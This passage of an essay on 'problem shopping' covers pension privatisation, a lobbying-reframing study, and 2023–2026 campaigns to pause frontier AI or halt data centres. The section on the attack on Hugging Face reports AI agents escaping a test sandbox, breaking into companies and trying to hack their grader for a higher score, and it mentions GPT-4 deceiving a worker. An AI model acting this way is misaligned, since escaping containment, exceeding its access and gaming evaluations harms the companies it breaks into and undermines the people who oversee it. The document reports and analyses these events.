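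In the United States, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, campaigned for private accounts before the World Bank took them up, and stepped up its efforts afterwards. President George W. Bush made private accounts a major proposal in 2005. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) recounts that his administration first tried to convince Americans that Social Security, the federal pension scheme, was in a crisis that required immediate action. The public reacted badly to the idea of "privatising" it, so the White House began calling the accounts "personal" instead of "private". The new name never caught on. AARP, a large and wealthy lobby for older Americans, strongly opposed the plan, and it failed.

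The World Bank had become more critical of private accounts by then. Fewer governments adopted them from the mid-2000s, and the 2008 financial crisis made it even harder to win support for them. Supporters continued anyway, and Béland and Howlett mention Michael Tanner of the Cato Institute, who was still promoting privatisation in 2014, when it was off the federal agenda.

### Whether ageing was a reason or an excuse

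Béland and Howlett claim that economists often promoted private accounts regardless of what problems a country's existing pensions had or how well they were working. They say think tanks such as the Cato Institute campaigned for the accounts without ever considering which problems the accounts were meant to solve.

Supporters of private pensions could answer that ageing really did strain public pensions, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose a scheme pays each pensioner 40% of the average wage out of current workers' contributions. Each worker has to contribute 10% of the average wage if there are four workers per pensioner, and 20% if there are only two. As the number of workers per pensioner falls, the government must raise contributions, cut pensions, make people retire later or find the money elsewhere.

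It is less clear that private accounts relieve this strain. Suppose the government lets workers put 5 of those 20 percentage points into their own accounts. It still owes current retirees the same pensions, but it has lost a quarter of the money to pay them. It has to tax or borrow to replace that money, possibly for decades, until the workers with accounts retire and claim less from the state. If it borrows the whole amount, the new public debt offsets the new private saving.

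Whether private accounts were a suitable remedy therefore depends on which problem their supporters had in mind. The accounts could eventually help the government's long-term budget, because the state no longer promises a fixed amount. But they mostly shift the risk of inadequate income in old age from the state to retirees. A generation that lives longer than expected has to stretch its savings further, and nobody is obliged to make up the difference.

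The United States also had a precedent for a different remedy. In 1983 Congress amended the Social Security Act to address the scheme's short-term and long-term financial problems while keeping its basic structure. Supporters of private accounts could reasonably reply that the scheme needed something more drastic, because its finances were in question again two decades later. But to support that argument, they would have to compare private accounts with another round of adjustments.

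The places that adopted private accounts don't reveal whether advocates were sincerely worried about ageing. Privatisation did not start in the countries with the most pensioners, since Latin America had younger populations than Western Europe in the 1990s. But a country with few pensioners has fewer existing pensions to pay during the changeover, and its workers have longer to save before the population ages, so someone sincerely worried about ageing might well start there. Adoption also shows where advocates succeeded, which may differ from where they tried hardest.

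The case supports a narrower conclusion than the one Béland and Howlett draw. Many supporters probably wanted private accounts before they took up ageing, but that doesn't mean they never thought about it.

### The other side had a favourite tool too

The opponents of privatisation had also long been committed to an instrument, social insurance, in which payroll contributions entitle workers to benefits. It began in Germany under Otto von Bismarck in the late nineteenth century. In the United States, members of the American Association for Labor Legislation, founded in 1905, recommended it as protection against risks ranging from illness to unemployment. The International Labour Organization has promoted it around the world since the interwar period, and later clashed with the World Bank over pensions.

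When Congress adopted old-age insurance in 1935, President Franklin Roosevelt had a political reason for preferring to fund it through workers' contributions rather than ordinary taxes. He thought that workers who had contributed would regard their pensions as an earned right, which would make it harder for later conservative politicians to take them away. This reason has little to do with how much poverty either method would reduce.

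Federal officials then spent decades defending and extending the system. They and their allies outside government controlled who sat on the advisory councils that planned its development, which ensured that the councils favoured expansion. Robert Ball, a former Social Security commissioner, helped negotiate the 1983 amendments and in 1986 co-founded an organisation named after the tool, the National Academy of Social Insurance.

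Béland and Howlett describe the 2005 fight as a clash between two instrument constituencies. Their account of the American officials is a little inconsistent, since they also say the officials worked to reduce poverty in old age, and in one place call them an epistemic community, the term for experts united by shared knowledge of a problem. Both descriptions can fit, because people can care about a problem for their whole careers and still become so attached to one way of dealing with it that they fill the advisory councils with friends.

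### The six tests applied

| Test | Forest groups | Supporters of private pensions |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Remedy first, on Boscarino's general finding | Remedy first; the link to ageing came later |
| Persistence | One remedy over 24 years | Campaign continued after the defeat of 2005 and the crisis of 2008 |
| Fit | Good for habitat and soil; varies with the problem | Partial and slow for public budgets; doubtful for old people's incomes |
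| Rival remedies | Open | Weak, if Béland and Howlett are right about the think tanks |
| Contrary evidence | Open | Mixed: the World Bank became more critical, while Cato continued |
| Disclosure | Broad aims stated openly | Varied from one supporter to another |

In both cases, the advocates' persistence is weaker evidence than it seems. Boscarino chose one remedy and followed it, so her study was likely to find groups that kept wanting it and unlikely to reveal remedies that they tried and dropped. In the pension case, populations were still ageing in 2014, so someone who honestly believed that private accounts were the answer would still have been saying so. A country with a healthy public scheme would provide a better test, because if advocates pressed for accounts there too, ageing could hardly have been the main reason. Béland and Howlett say that this happened but name no such country.

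Piross points out that when a constituency promotes one instrument in concert, the result can be an "oversupply" of it, because experts who concentrate on that instrument may spend less time exploring alternatives. This can happen without anyone concealing anything. A consultant who has set up private accounts in five countries knows them well and will probably bring them up with a sixth government that hires her. The same applies to an official who has spent thirty years administering social insurance.

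Béland and Howlett attribute the World Bank's change of position to new experts who joined its leadership and had less sympathy for privatisation. The Bank may have changed its view without many of the original supporters changing theirs. When a large organisation drops a remedy, it is worth checking whether the same people are still in charge before concluding that contrary evidence persuaded them.

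Disclosure has to be judged separately for each supporter. Some members of the financial industry backed private accounts because pension contributions would fund investment, and any of them who spoke publicly only about ageing would fail the test. The Cato Institute's general preference for a smaller state was publicly known. The Sierra Club's published aims count in its favour, but they don't show why it stressed one threat to forests over another in a particular year.

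On this evidence, the pension campaign looks more like problem shopping than the forest campaign, mainly because its members were united by a tool, whereas the conservation groups had a broader purpose in common. The best evidence of problem shopping would be a group rejecting an equally good substitute for its remedy, but neither case includes an example.

### How often a new argument changes a debate

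People can easily overestimate how much advocates gain by finding a better problem. The political scientist William Riker collected a dozen cases in which tacticians won by changing what an argument was about. In one, Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington State opposed a military plan to ship nerve gas from Okinawa through Seattle. The Pentagon abandoned that route, but Magnuson still wanted to keep the gas away from the Northwest, and talking about its dangers did not win him enough votes. He argued instead that the Nixon administration had ignored a resolution requiring the president to consult the Senate. His colleagues cared about the Senate's rights, and they voted to ban the shipment.

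Magnuson succeeded by keeping his remedy and changing the stated problem. Baumgartner and colleagues object that a collection of such stories doesn't show how often the tactic fails. They set out to measure how often an issue is reframed, meaning that participants come to understand it in a new way.

The team selected organisations from the reports that lobbying organisations in Washington have to file, giving more weight to the most active. They then asked an in-house lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for clinical social workers in nursing facilities. Between 1999 and 2002 the team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, recorded the arguments on each side, and usually returned to the issue 18 to 24 months later. They called a reframing complete if a new way of seeing the issue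 had come to dominate the debate, and partial if it had joined the existing arguments without displacing them.

Only four of the 98 issues had changed in either sense, one completely and three partly. Excluding issues that had already concluded by the time of the interviews, the figure is four out of 85, or about 5%. Given sampling error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1% to 10%. Even 10% is low for a city where so many people work to present issues favourably. Policy itself changed more often, with some change on 41% of the issues over the four years that the team followed them.

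The four cases give even less encouragement to a clever lobbyist than the total does:

- The complete reframing concerned a 3% federal tax on telephone bills, which dated from the Spanish-American War of 1898. Nearly 100 groups wanted to abolish it, and only two members of the House voted against them in 2000. The bill stalled in the Senate, the economy weakened, and legislators began to see the tax as $5 billion a year that the government needed. The campaigners lost because of the new frame, and their cause then moved to the courts, which ended the tax on long-distance calls.
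- One partial reframing concerned roads in national forests. The Clinton administration had banned new ones, citing environmental damage and the cost of maintaining existing roads, while the timber industry objected that it would lose access. Officials under President Bush, who disliked the ban but did not think they could simply discard it, introduced the argument that local managers should decide.
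- A bankruptcy bill turned partly into an argument about abortion when Republicans added a provision to protect anti-abortion groups from civil claims over clinic protests.
- In a dispute over taxing internet sales, shops added an argument about fairness between businesses to the existing one about new taxes and lost revenue.

The first case was due to a change in the economy, and the next two were due to people already in government. Businesses outside government supplied the new argument only in the last case.

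Part of the difficulty is the number of advocates involved. The median issue had 19 prominent advocates, with a median of eight on each side. An advocate with a new argument has to persuade allies to adopt it while equally knowledgeable opponents try to discredit it. Those allies may have reasons to refuse. For example, environmental groups and carmakers were on the same side over rules to reduce sulphur in petrol, and an argument that reminded them of their other disputes over clean air could have damaged the coalition.

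Organisations also invest in the arguments they already use. Lockheed Martin's Washington office works continually to develop evidence that the C-130 transport plane is successful, useful and good value. A new argument would require new evidence and perhaps different experts. An expert reporters have consulted for years about the health effects of steel-mill emissions is not the obvious person to explain that the mills are economically inefficient.

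Changing arguments can also damage a lobbyist's reputation. When she takes her case to a congressional aide, she is asking the aide to recommend it to a legislator. If she returns a few months later with a completely different reason for the same proposal, the aide may wonder what was wrong with the first one. Lobbyists who expect congressional staff to apply this everyday version of the persistence test have a reason to avoid conspicuous problem surfing.

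Events outside advocates' control can temporarily reduce these obstacles. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, lobbyists in Washington rushed to present existing proposals as national security measures. A trade association for makers of road signs asked for more federal money, arguing that better street signs would prevent traffic jams after a terrorist attack. Baumgartner and colleagues treat this as farce, but add that some groups did attach proposals they had already been working on to the security legislation that followed.

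These findings are compatible with Boscarino's. She studied which problems advocates attach a remedy to, while Baumgartner and colleagues measured whether a whole debate changed and did not count how many people had tried to change it. Their interviews suggest that advocates readily add arguments without giving up the old ones. They suggest that an environmental lobbyist who opposes nuclear power on safety grounds would happily mention its financial risks if that helped. Shifting attention between familiar arguments is much easier than getting everyone to accept a new one, and it may be enough for a problem surfer.

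The two studies also cover very different lengths of time. A slow change that shows up in 24 years of magazines could look like no change over two Congresses. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of capital punishment, where DNA tests and overturned convictions gradually drew more press and public attention to the risk of executing innocent people.

Most of the 98 issues were already well advanced when the interviews began, and many concerned long-standing problems. The study therefore examined changes to established descriptions, and its authors stress that it could not examine how an issue is first described. An advocate who arrives before a description is settled has fewer entrenched arguments to displace, so the low rate of reframing is a poor guide to her chances.

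## Calls to pause advanced AI development, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 few legislators had a settled idea of what was dangerous about AI, so campaigners were unusually free to choose how to describe the danger. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute is a think tank that has worked since 2014 to steer technology away from extreme, large-scale risks. More than 27,000 people had signed the letter by early May.

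Related demands followed over the next three and a half years. On 22 October 2025 the same institute launched a statement against superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch, and Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) gives the institute's own account. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, signed it and then went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On 29 September 2026 more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on "frontier AI",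 by which they meant advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) carries the text, and the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the number of supporters.

| Text | Problems named | Remedy | Condition for lifting it |
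|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Propaganda, lost jobs, machines that replace people, loss of control of civilisation | At least six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4; a government moratorium if companies do not act quickly | No formal condition; developers should use the time to agree protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | In the announcement: economic displacement, lost freedoms, loss of dignity and control, national security, extinction | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
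| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Automated AI research that outruns people's ability to understand or control the results | US support for an international effort to build the tools for slowing down | None needed, since the letter does not ask for a slowdown yet |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | AI that speeds up its own development; the attack on Hugging Face | Slower progress, through outside evaluators inside companies, agreements among democracies, and then global agreements | No end date; companies take the time they need to make models safe, and evaluators confirm it |
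| Moratorium call, September 2026 | Existential threat, fraud, surveillance, weapons, misinformation, lost entry-level jobs, concentrated power and wealth | An immediate halt to developing, deploying, selling and financing frontier AI | Independent certification; disclosure about safety; legal duties and liability; a ban on capabilities nobody can reliably control; strict controls in critical sectors |

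*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared four recent open letters on AI governance, and its title would also suit these five texts. Reporters have sometimes missed the differences. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) correctly described the July letter as a request for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary, but *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (6abc, 2026), a CNN story, said that staff had urged the government to slow the pace. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), based on interviews with 57 AI professionals and an analysis of millions of articles and posts, may explain the mistake. It found that whether to slow down or speed up is central to one of the three main debates through which people make sense of AI, and warned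 that nuanced positions are difficult to promote when people fall back on familiar frames.

Signatories of the superintelligence statement have disagreed about what it means. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it was only a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Who is right depends on how soon scientists could reach the consensus that the statement requires before the prohibition is lifted. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, says experts are divided between those who put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2% to 20% and those who put it at 90% or more. Nobody could lift the prohibition while experts remain that far apart.

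The condition for lifting a ban is often a better guide to a campaign's main concern than its list of harms. If a town bans lorries from its high street because of noise, fumes and danger to children, but promises to lift the ban when somebody builds a safe crossing, its main concern is probably the children. The 2023 letter names propaganda and lost jobs, but a system could satisfy the safety protocols it wanted developers to write and still produce propaganda or replace clerks. The letter also asked for watermarks and for institutions to cope with economic disruption, but as separate work to be done in parallel. The 2025 statement adds public support as a condition, which would also give a say to people who worry mainly about work or civil liberties. The moratorium call has the broadest conditions, although none is mainly about entry-level jobs or concentrated wealth.

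### One main danger or a long list

MIRI's main reason for stopping is loss of control, meaning that AI systems could act against human intentions and nobody could stop or correct them. The institute spent many years on technical research into this problem before it campaigned for a halt. Soares signed the 2023 letter as MIRI's executive director, though the letter's list of harms was much longer than his own. He rejects milder remedies because of the same danger. He thinks human security measures would be useless once machines were rapidly improving themselves.

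PauseAI, a campaign group that began in 2023, lists many harms. It is named after its remedy and not after a particular problem, like the National Academy of Social Insurance in the pensions case. This makes recruiting easier, because people who fear for their jobs and people who fear human extinction can both join. In March 2026 PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute and another campaign group, ControlAI, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Other supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

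A powerful technology may well cause many harms, so listing many is not in itself problem shopping. A researcher could compare dated versions of PauseAI's list with news coverage to see whether the list has followed the headlines. Boscarino used the magazines of forest groups in a similar way.

In a rough comparison of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 and 2025 texts, the later list of main harms omits propaganda and adds national security, civil liberties and human dignity. The additions suit the 2025 signatories, who include a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI. This looks a little like problem surfing, but the institute's remedy also changed, from a short pause on systems beyond GPT-4 to an open-ended prohibition on far more capable ones.

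The Future of Life Institute also uses different remedies for different harms. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the institute had supported the EU's AI Act, action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI, and arms control for autonomous weapons. In 2026 it began working with Florida's state agencies on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. Unlike Kingdon's transit supporters, the institute has not carried one remedy from problem to problem.

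### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a locked testing environment and reached the internet. They broke into at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading proponent of faster AI development, said that the incident had forced the company to pause its training. He later said that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt.

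The attack was a focusing event, and people with a proposal ready were well placed to use it. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later, but its text doesn't mention the attack, and its stated problem is the automation of AI research. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic had published research on that problem in June and had asked the major laboratories to consider a coordinated pause. The proposal was therefore circulating before anybody outside the companies involved knew about the attack. Journalists did some of the coupling between the two. CNN's caption said that AI workers were calling for a slowdown "after extensive OpenAI security incident".

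In September, Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that within six to twelve months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is less than a firm forecast, but readers will be able to check it by the autumn of 2027.

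Pause advocates had predicted something like the attack, but only in general terms. The 2023 letter warned of "digital minds" that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control, which is too vague to count as much of a prediction. Its footnotes cite a 2022 article that comes closer, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, by the AI researcher Michael K. Cohen and colleagues. The title roughly describes what Amodei says the agents attempted when they tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated them. In its 2023 answers to critics, the institute also mentioned a milder example, in which GPT-4 could be prompted to trick a worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

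AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) has some basis for claiming that researchers had warned for more than a decade that AI could escape human control. The researchers had predicted the type of behaviour, but not when or at which company it would occur.

The attack is weaker evidence for their view than it may seem, because ordinary carelessness about computer security could also have caused it. Alberto mentions both explanations in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* and says the choice between them is irrelevant to his argument, but it matters a great deal to how strongly the attack supports their view. Suppose an observer sees a 20% chance that advanced AI will prove very hard to control. She thinks an attack like this by 2026 was 80% likely if it will, and 40% likely if it won't. On these invented figures, the attack should raise her estimate to 33%.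 Someone who thought careless companies were almost certain to suffer such an attack eventually would hardly change her estimate.

The attack also suited remedies other than a slowdown:

- Nvidia formed a coalition with Adobe, CrowdStrike and others to build safety and cybersecurity tools.
- In September, 22 political leaders referred to incidents of this kind when they asked for mandatory testing before deployment and a possible new institution under the United Nations, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out that their declaration did not outright suggest a slowdown.
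- Scientists, lawmakers and campaigners at a conference in New York wanted inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms. According to El Cronista's *UN*, they said the summer's incidents had demonstrated that loss of control was not science fiction.

These people were not necessarily being opportunistic. A stronger testing environment, outside inspection, a working off switch and slower development could each make another attack less likely or less harmful. But because the attack is a reason to adopt any of these measures, it does not show that a pause is the best one.

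### The quarrel over candour

Some of the harshest accusations of dishonesty come from within the movement, where critics say advocates understate their views. In 2023 Conjecture, a London AI safety company whose chief executive, Connor Leahy, had signed the pause letter, accused safety advocates of hiding their main worry behind milder proposals. It said they privately thought companies should stop building the most advanced systems but publicly asked for less because they expected politicians to dismiss them as extremists.

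This would be the reverse of the usual failure of disclosure, because the advocates would be playing down the problem they feared most.

In 2026, Soares went through "Pacing the Frontier" clause by clause and made a similar complaint. The statement begins by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". He answered that engineers who feared a bridge might collapse would not begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. He also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected that readers would take this to mean models breaking out of test environments, while signatories meant machines that replace humanity. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. He was still glad that the statement existed.

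Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and defends it. He argues that the letter would have lost many signatures if it had said "stop", and that people can support preparation without agreeing about the danger. Even with the mild wording, only a minority of staff signed. Using employee numbers from LinkedIn, Andrew Trask estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Senior people signed at a higher rate. Employees who didn't sign may have been busy or nervous rather than opposed.

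Conjecture's charge does not fit the letter well, because many signatories stated their own views openly. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", and his colleague Micah Carroll said that people might urgently want an international slowdown or an indefinite ban. But Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, and another signatory said he was not in favour of stopping. The mild wording therefore reflects some real disagreement among the signatories, as one would expect from an incompletely theorised agreement.

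It could still mislead someone who read only the letter. An official who took "emerging risks" to mean faulty test environments might fund better ones and believe this addressed the signatories' main concern.

### A remedy in search of reasons, or a remedy that follows from the risk

Critics can argue that pause advocates have kept one remedy and changed the reasons. On this account, advocates wanted to stop in 2023, when the models were fairly weak, and have treated everything since as further support. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for AI developers, identifies a gap in the early calls for a moratorium, which were not linked to tests for dangerous capabilities. It suggests that companies should pause when such tests find sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. If nothing specific triggers a remedy, outsiders will find it hard to distinguish from a standing preference.

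Amodei says a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could explain what to do with the extra time. The models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, and he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In 2023, however, the Future of Life Institute proposed using the time to write safety protocols and build institutions. It admitted that this would take longer than six months and said a pause could "help channel the political will". Amodei's objection is convincing about laboratory research, but less so about institutions, which take years to set up and can be studied without an advanced model.

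Advocates reply that the remedy follows directly from the risk, because if nobody knows how to control a type of machine, waiting until somebody does is an obvious precaution. They can also say that the evidence has grown, since a model could be induced to trick a worker in 2023 and agents broke into companies in 2026. If they are right, continuing to call for a pause counts little against them.

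This reply works better for loss of control than for the other harms. People can commit fraud, spread misinformation and carry out surveillance with systems already on sale, and the 2023 letter would not have restricted those. The 2026 moratorium call is more consistent because it covers deployment and sale as well as development, but it applies only to frontier AI, so a fraudster could switch to an older model. For campaigners who worry mainly about electricity and water, local moratoriums on data centres are a more direct remedy.

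Others question the motives behind Amodei's proposal. China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies". Alberto reports that some readers saw his essay as marketing before Anthropic's planned sale of shares. A warning that a product is dangerous may frighten investors, but it also implies that the product is powerful. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* confirms that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft documents for a share sale.

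### Applying the tests to each group

The July letter is missing from the table below because its signatories are individuals with different aims.

| Test | Future of Life Institute | MIRI | PauseAI | Amodei | Moratorium coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Problem first | Problem first | Remedy in its name from the start | Problem first | Harms first, by its own account |
| Persistence | Both the remedy and the list of harms changed | Same main reason throughout | Open | Too early to say | Too early to say |
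| Fit | Good for control, weak for propaganda and jobs | Direct, if governments can enforce it | Varies with the harm | Depends on how companies use the time | Varies with the harm |
| Rival remedies | Supports several others | Argues that milder ones would fail | Open | Considered a pause and rejected it | Earlier called for binding regulation |
| Contrary evidence | Mixed | Acknowledges that experts disagree | Open | Reports his own company's failures | Little in the statement |
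| Disclosure | Mostly good | Strong | Open about the remedy | Reasons stated; interest publicly known | Reasons stated; emphasis varies |

The Future of Life Institute's record on disclosure is mostly good because it said in 2023 that the pause was partly a way to build political support. Six months after the institute published its open letter calling for the pause, its president, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop companies from working towards more powerful models. Signatories might have wanted to know about this expectation before they signed.

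The Future of Life Institute's handling of evidence is less impressive. When it launched the superintelligence statement, it published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, then said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5%, which could include people with no opinion. The 64% figure is a much more direct measure of opposition, and it is already a large majority.

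MIRI passes most of the tests, though it could still be wrong about the danger or about whether governments could enforce a halt. For PauseAI, the test of rival remedies would probably be the most informative. It would show whether PauseAI would ask for less if a government offered strong rules against fraud and help for displaced workers. If PauseAI still wanted the same pause, loss of control might have been its main reason all along, in which case it should say so prominently.

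Amodei has worked on AI risks since at least 2016 and changed his preferred remedy as his view of the evidence changed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) asked for transparency and independent evaluation. By September he also wanted slower progress. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that he wanted companies to use the time for better operations, alignment, research into how models work, and testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for legislation including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people. He rejected stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

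Mowshowitz argues in his reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei has to believe careful management can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. That is a reason to examine Amodei's rejection of a pause closely. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he would be more convincing if he said what evidence would persuade him of that.

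The moratorium coalition brings together groups that work on labour rights, racial justice, education, the environment and other issues. They say they documented these harms and called for binding regulation long before September 2026, which counts in their favour on the test of order. Their statement gives several reasons for a halt, but the day after its release the centre that hosted it published an opinion piece called *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*. One headline is weak evidence of why more than 60 supporters signed, and many may have done so mainly because of surveillance or lost jobs.

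## The campaign to halt new data centres

On 23 October 2025 the American environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national halt to the approval and construction of large new data centres, the buildings full of servers on which companies train and run AI models. Its *Environmental Group Calls for Nationwide Moratorium on All New Data Centers* (2025) cited water, energy use, household utility bills and fossil fuels. A year later the group also wanted a brake on advanced AI itself. On its website, Schlosberg and Jones (2026) warned in *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* that AI development by American companies threatened the economy, democracy and the planet.

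The dated documents only partly fit Kingdon's mass transit story, in which supporters kept their remedy and changed their reasons. Politicians introduced several of the new reasons for the halt, and when Food & Water Watch took up human extinction, it cited that problem in support of a different bill.

### How the list of reasons grew

Food & Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025) announced a letter to Congress on 8 December 2025. The letter, Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), repeated the original reasons and added lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration. None of the signatories was recognisably an AI safety organisation, and many, judging by names such as Frack Action and the Coalition to Stop CO2 Pipelines, had fought other kinds of construction before.

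Eight days later Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, became probably the first member of Congress to endorse a national halt. *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025) reports that he cited AI's effects on employment and on children's development, so he supported the environmentalists' remedy largely for his own reasons. In February 2026, Sanders agreed in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that the environmental impact was real, but said it was not the only concern.

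On 25 March Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, announced a bill to pause the building of new data centres. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's Senate office presented the bill as a "reasonable pause" in AI development for the safety of humanity. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the sponsors also talked about layoffs, lonely teenagers, online privacy, fake images of politicians and machines beyond human control. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

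More than 520 organisations sent Congress a second letter on 11 June. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) quotes a passage from it that appears word for word in the December letter. The groups' main argument had not changed, although the coalition had more than doubled and Sanders had spent months talking about human survival.

Food & Water Watch first made extinction a main argument in September, when Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed another bill. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The group's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence* asked supporters to urge Congress to pass it, and cited AI scientists who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 10%. The group's message for the data-centre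 bill, *Congress: No New Data Centers!*, was limited to utility bills, water, climate and disrupted communities.

| Text | Local and environmental problems | Economic and social problems | Danger from advanced AI | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy position, October 2025 | Water, energy use, bills, fossil fuels | None | None | Halt to new large data centres |
| First letter, December 2025 | Water, energy use, bills, emissions | Jobs, social instability, economic concentration | None | Halt to new data centres |
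| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, March 2026 | Bills, climate, environment, local consent | Jobs, concentrated wealth, privacy, civil rights | Extinction, loss of control | Halt to building and upgrading AI data centres; limits on chip exports |
| Second letter as announced, June 2026 | Water, energy use, bills, emissions | Jobs, social instability, economic concentration | None | Halt to new hyperscale (very large) data centres |
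| Superintelligence petition, September 2026 | Data centres harming communities, in passing | None | Extinction, loss of control | Ban on superintelligence; pause in advanced AI |
| Schlosberg and Jones, November 2026 | The planet | The economy, democracy | Advanced AI as the target | A brake on advanced AI |

Popularity may have influenced these choices. In a February poll that Noor describes, people compared pairs of worries about data centres and picked utility costs 64% of the time and energy consumption 59% of the time. By late September, a Quinnipiac poll had found that 79% of voters thought safety more important than innovation in AI. *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, a Common Dreams opinion piece from Food & Water Watch's partner organisation, used that poll to urge Democrats to "win big in November" by supporting both a halt and a superintelligence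 ban. This is some evidence of problem surfing. But the group did not stop raising water and bills when AI safety became popular, and it did not claim that saving water would prevent extinction.

### What the bill would halt, and for how long

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would cover any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It would also cover sites with a capacity above 20 megawatts if they have liquid cooling for the hardware or supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers, both typical of AI. Companies could keep running their existing data centres but could not upgrade them, and they would have to stop work on half-built ones.

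To lift the halt, Congress would have to pass laws that achieve all of the following, and state expressly that the halt is over:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to check that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families' health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the gains from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and spread the companies' wealth.
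- New data centres do not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and need the consent of the communities they affect.

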